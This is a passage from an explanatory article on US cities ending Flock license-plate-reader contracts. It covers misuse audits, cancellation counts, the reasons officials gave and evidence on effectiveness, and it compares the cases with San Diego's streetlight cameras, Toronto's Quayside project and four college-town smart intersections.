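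Stronger evidence comes from the internet. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after news broke in June 2013 that the US government was monitoring online activity. Some people had apparently stopped reading about terrorism, even though doing so is legal. But public interest in a topic changes for many reasons, and a web page is easier to avoid than a road on the way to work.

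The plate database can't show whether drivers avoid the cameras, because a canceled trip leaves no record and a detour could look like a fall in traffic. Measuring avoidance would take independent data on trips, such as a travel survey, from before and after the cameras went up.

Other residents have responded more openly. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke walks to a busy street a few times a week and blocks a Flock camera's view with a sign on a long pole. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes this protest and more destructive ones. Crystal's police ended their involvement with Flock that September, after residents raised privacy concerns.

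### How a local camera joins a national network

Police investigators search plate-reader records to find out where a car has been. Software also compares each new plate with a "hot list" of vehicles that are stolen, connected to a crime or linked to a missing person. When it finds a match, it alerts officers, who decide what to do.

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Its customers can search data from other participating communities, so a detective can follow a car from town to town. But a town that joins also has to worry about how officers elsewhere use data on its residents' movements.

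California law forbids local police from sharing license plate data with federal agencies. But in October 2025, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that a Flock pilot program had let federal agencies search local data without the police departments' knowledge. Mission Local (2026) reported that a later internal audit in San Francisco found that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched the city's data. An audit in Mountain View, California, found searches that used terms such as "ICE" and "immigration."

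Unlike some other auditors, those in Pasadena, California, found no misuse and traced every search to a log, according to Pasadena Now (2026). But a log's usefulness depends on the reason the officer enters. In Los Angeles, officers type case details into an open text box, and the police commission's inspector general found that this made misuse much harder to spot.

### Los Angeles lets a contract lapse

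In March 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the police, began asking how Flock Safety stored and shared data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). On July 10, the commission's Office of the Inspector General published its review of the department's automated license plate readers (ALPRs), *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The review found that the department's 2023 agreement let Flock use the data for any purpose. It also found no written agreement on how Flock should protect the plate data of another company, Axon, although officers searched that data through Flock's software.

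The department let the agreement expire the next day. On July 14 the commission suspended new cameras and contracts until the city had gathered public input and reassessed its vendors.

Los Angeles kept using plate readers from other vendors, however. Flock had supplied 138 of the police department's 298 pole-mounted cameras. Other vendors had supplied about 1,500 cameras inside police cars, 140 on car roofs and seven on trailers, so Flock's share of the total was about 7 percent. Flock described the department's withdrawal as a pause, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reported that the two sides were still negotiating in September.

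The city also acted more on the risk of misuse than on known misuse. In July 2025, the department checked its own searches for the terms "ICE" and "immigration" and found neither. But officers could have given other reasons for their searches, and the check didn't cover other parts of the Department of Homeland Security.

### Counting the places that quit

At least 30 localities switched off Flock cameras or canceled contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Its examples are liberal college towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon. By August the movement had spread, and two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, had quit Flock on the same day, according to Gioino's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026).

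Several organizations have tried to count the cancellations. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) gives a figure from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a figure from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal organization that is suing two cities over their plate readers, publishes a database that includes a stated reason for most places.

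| Who counted | Period | Places | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, in Curl | Year to mid-July 2026 | More than 55 | Localities that ended Flock contracts |
| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Canceled contracts with any vendor, excluding pauses and switches to another vendor |

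These counts are more consistent than they look. Secure Justice recorded 165 cancellations in 2026, including 90 in August, four times as many as in July. That leaves about 50 for the first half of the year, which is compatible with the ACLU's figure. The Institute for Justice's count is higher mainly because it covers two more months of the surge. It may be slightly too high because it lists the city of Newburgh, New York, twice.

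A Flock spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities use the company's products. The 214 places that left would be about 4 percent of that number. But Flock didn't publish the number of new customers, and its ratio may leave out contracts that were ended early, which account for 21 of the 30 cancellations that the Institute for Justice lists for October.

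Some places stopped using the cameras after state action, not because their residents objected. In late August, Texas's governor barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida's transportation department banned plate readers from state highways. Plano, Texas, and Live Oak, Florida, then dropped theirs. Earlier in the year, Spokane County, Washington, had deactivated nearly 100 cameras after a new state privacy law.

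### The reasons officials gave

Immigration enforcement dominated the early debate. In its *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025), the City of Cambridge said it had weighed data privacy and security and the importance of remaining a welcoming city. Later decisions had a broader basis. None of the Institute for Justice's 30 summaries for October 2026 mentions immigration or federal agents. Most cite privacy, misuse, distrust of the company or general objections from residents. Each summary is only a sentence long, so "privacy" may sometimes include worries about immigration enforcement.

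Six of the 30 mention money or usefulness. Rowan County, North Carolina, thought it could spend the money better elsewhere, and a sheriff in Georgia said the costs outweighed the benefits. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the system was less useful now that other local governments had stopped using it. Each camera's value depends partly on the others in the network, so when one city leaves, the next has a reason to leave too.

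An objection to poor results calls for a different response than an objection to how police use the data. If a camera misses too many stolen cars, a better one might satisfy the critics, but it would make matters worse for someone who fears that federal agents will track their family. SoundThinking could use accuracy data to answer the complaint that ShotSpotter was unreliable. That kind of data would not answer the complaint about plate readers in San Francisco, because the searches that the audit called improper depended on the system working.

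AI adds to the possible uses of sensors. Flock lets police search its cameras' footage for keywords and people, which a city that bought the cameras to read license plates may not have expected.

### What police get from the cameras

Police chiefs say plate readers help them solve crimes. Los Angeles's chief, Jim McDonnell, called them very valuable for locating violent offenders and stolen vehicles, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). Albany's chief said they had helped with hit-and-runs and commercial burglaries. Tempe, Arizona, credited its Flock cameras with helping police even as it ended the contract, according to *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026).

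According to the Los Angeles inspector general's review, alerts in August and September 2025 led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles and to 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, about one for every two recoveries, the camera had matched the plate correctly but the vehicle turned out not to be stolen. An outdated entry on the hot list is one possible cause. These cases can be frightening, because officers often treat a match as a high-risk stop, calling in backup and ordering the driver out of the car.

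The Record attributes the 161 mistakes to Flock, but the figures come from the Axon system's cameras inside police cars, so they aren't evidence for or against the Flock cameras that the city stopped using. The department didn't record the outcome of alerts from its roof cameras.

Even complete records wouldn't show how much the cameras helped, because police would have found some of the 337 vehicles anyway, for instance after a neighbor reported an abandoned car. A better test compares similar places with and without the cameras. In a randomized trial published in 2011, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with plate readers did not measurably reduce crime in hot spots in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions. The trial tested whether a few readers on patrol cars deterred crime, so it doesn't rule out that a large network of fixed cameras helps detectives solve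 crimes.

More alerts don't necessarily mean more solved crimes. Oakland's Flock cameras produced 1.09 million alerts in 2025, according to a police report cited in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. More than 620,000 of them, about 1,700 a day, were for stolen vehicles or plates. Officers left some of these alerts switched off because there were too many to handle.

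The wave of cancellations could serve as a natural experiment, as Houston's shutdown of its red-light cameras did. Researchers could compare how many stolen cars police recovered and how many crimes they solved in places that cancelled and in similar places that kept their cameras.

### San Diego's streetlights and Toronto's waterfront

San Diego has shut down two camera systems. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors to inform residents about traffic and parking. The Sustainability Department proposed the project, and the police had no part in it. Police didn't realize for more than a year that about 3,000 streetlights had cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant.

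San Diego residents asked who could see the cameras' footage and whether the city was watching them. The cameras were off by late summer 2020. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans, which campaigned against the cameras.

The new use of the cameras also had unplanned benefits. They had filmed a sheriff's deputy shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy. A rule limiting the cameras to traffic data would have protected privacy, but it might also have kept this evidence out of court.

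San Diego later installed 500 streetlight cameras with Flock license plate readers, this time openly for police use. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the contract. Several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Nearly all officers lost access by noon the next day. The city is having the data deleted, except for what police had already saved as evidence.

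In the first dispute, people objected that a traffic system had become a police system. In the second, the police had run the system from the start, so people objected instead to uses beyond ordinary police work, by immigration authorities or by officers with private motives.

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan a district full of sensors at Quayside, on Toronto's waterfront. Before anything was installed, critics asked who would control the data the district would gather about people in public places. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert advising the company, resigned in 2018 because other firms in the district would not have to remove identifying details from the data as they collected it. In 2019 the public agency in charge of the waterfront limited the project to its original 12 acres, although the company had wanted a much larger area.

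Sidewalk Labs canceled the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty from the pandemic. The privacy campaign had helped shrink and delay the project, but it's unclear whether the campaign would have stopped it. The district had produced no results, so the objections could not have been a response to poor results.

### Four college towns

Asking residents earlier may prevent some of these conflicts. Sanfilippo and Frischmann's *Slow-governance in smart cities* (2023) used 253 documents and 62 news articles to compare smart intersections near four US universities. The intersections had features such as adaptive lights, cameras, and a phase that stops all cars so pedestrians can cross in any direction.

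| Town | How residents took part | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Madison, Wisconsin | Surveys, town halls, referendums and committee seats, for over a decade before construction | High satisfaction |
| Princeton, New Jersey | Public comments and meetings, mostly after installation | The town cut back automated ticketing, and accidents fell |
| College Station, Texas | Little voice beforehand | Drivers' frustration led operators to disable some features |
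| College Park, Maryland | Little voice beforehand | The system stayed despite frustration, and many drivers took detours |

None of the four towns abandoned its system. Princeton is the clearest case of public discussion changing a system. The town had installed the equipment after cars hit several pedestrians and cyclists, but it also shared camera footage with the police for automatic tickets. Residents hadn't expected that and considered it unfair, so the town scaled back the ticketing but kept the safer crossings.

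Residents of College Station objected when traffic signals held cars for pedestrians who often weren't there and traffic backed up. The operators returned to a signal pattern that favors drivers. Public pressure led them to prioritize reducing vehicle delay, which most traffic indicators already measure, over serving the few people on foot. Operators who follow residents' feedback can therefore neglect a minority as readily as those who follow an indicator.

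Sanfilippo and Frischmann argue that cities should settle such questions before they buy the technology. Madison's experience supports this, but four cases can't show that slow planning caused residents' satisfaction. Madison already had a strong walking culture, while College Station depends on cars, and residents might have responded differently even if both towns had planned the same way. News articles and public records also give only a rough picture of public opinion, especially in towns where few people spoke up.

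College Park shows why satisfaction alone is not enough to judge a program. Its intersections favored pedestrian safety more than the planners had expected, yet few people were happy with them. Sanfilippo and Frischmann suggest that limiting through-traffic would probably have had the same effect without collecting any data.

### Places that kept the cameras

Canceled contracts are more likely to make the news than renewed ones. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, vendors encourage cities to put surveillance contracts on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that a council approves together without debate (EFF, 2025). Cities can also join another government's purchasing agreement and skip competitive bidding. Residents may then learn about the cameras only after they are installed.

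Michigan Public reports that some cities debated the cameras and kept them for the sake of public safety. In March 2026, Berkeley, California, was considering additional Flock products while its Police Accountability Board warned about the vendor and the combined effect of many surveillance tools in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). One critic of the cancellations told PBS that cities should punish misuse and set proper guidelines instead of removing the cameras. Most people in the National Policing Institute's survey would probably agree, since three in five wanted to keep existing programs in some form.

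Residents can also want a sensor back. Chicago's voters favored bringing back gunshot detection in the same month that San Diego's council voted to remove its license plate readers. The difference may be partly that gunshot sensors don't record where everyone drives, but the ballot didn't ask Chicago's voters for their reasons.
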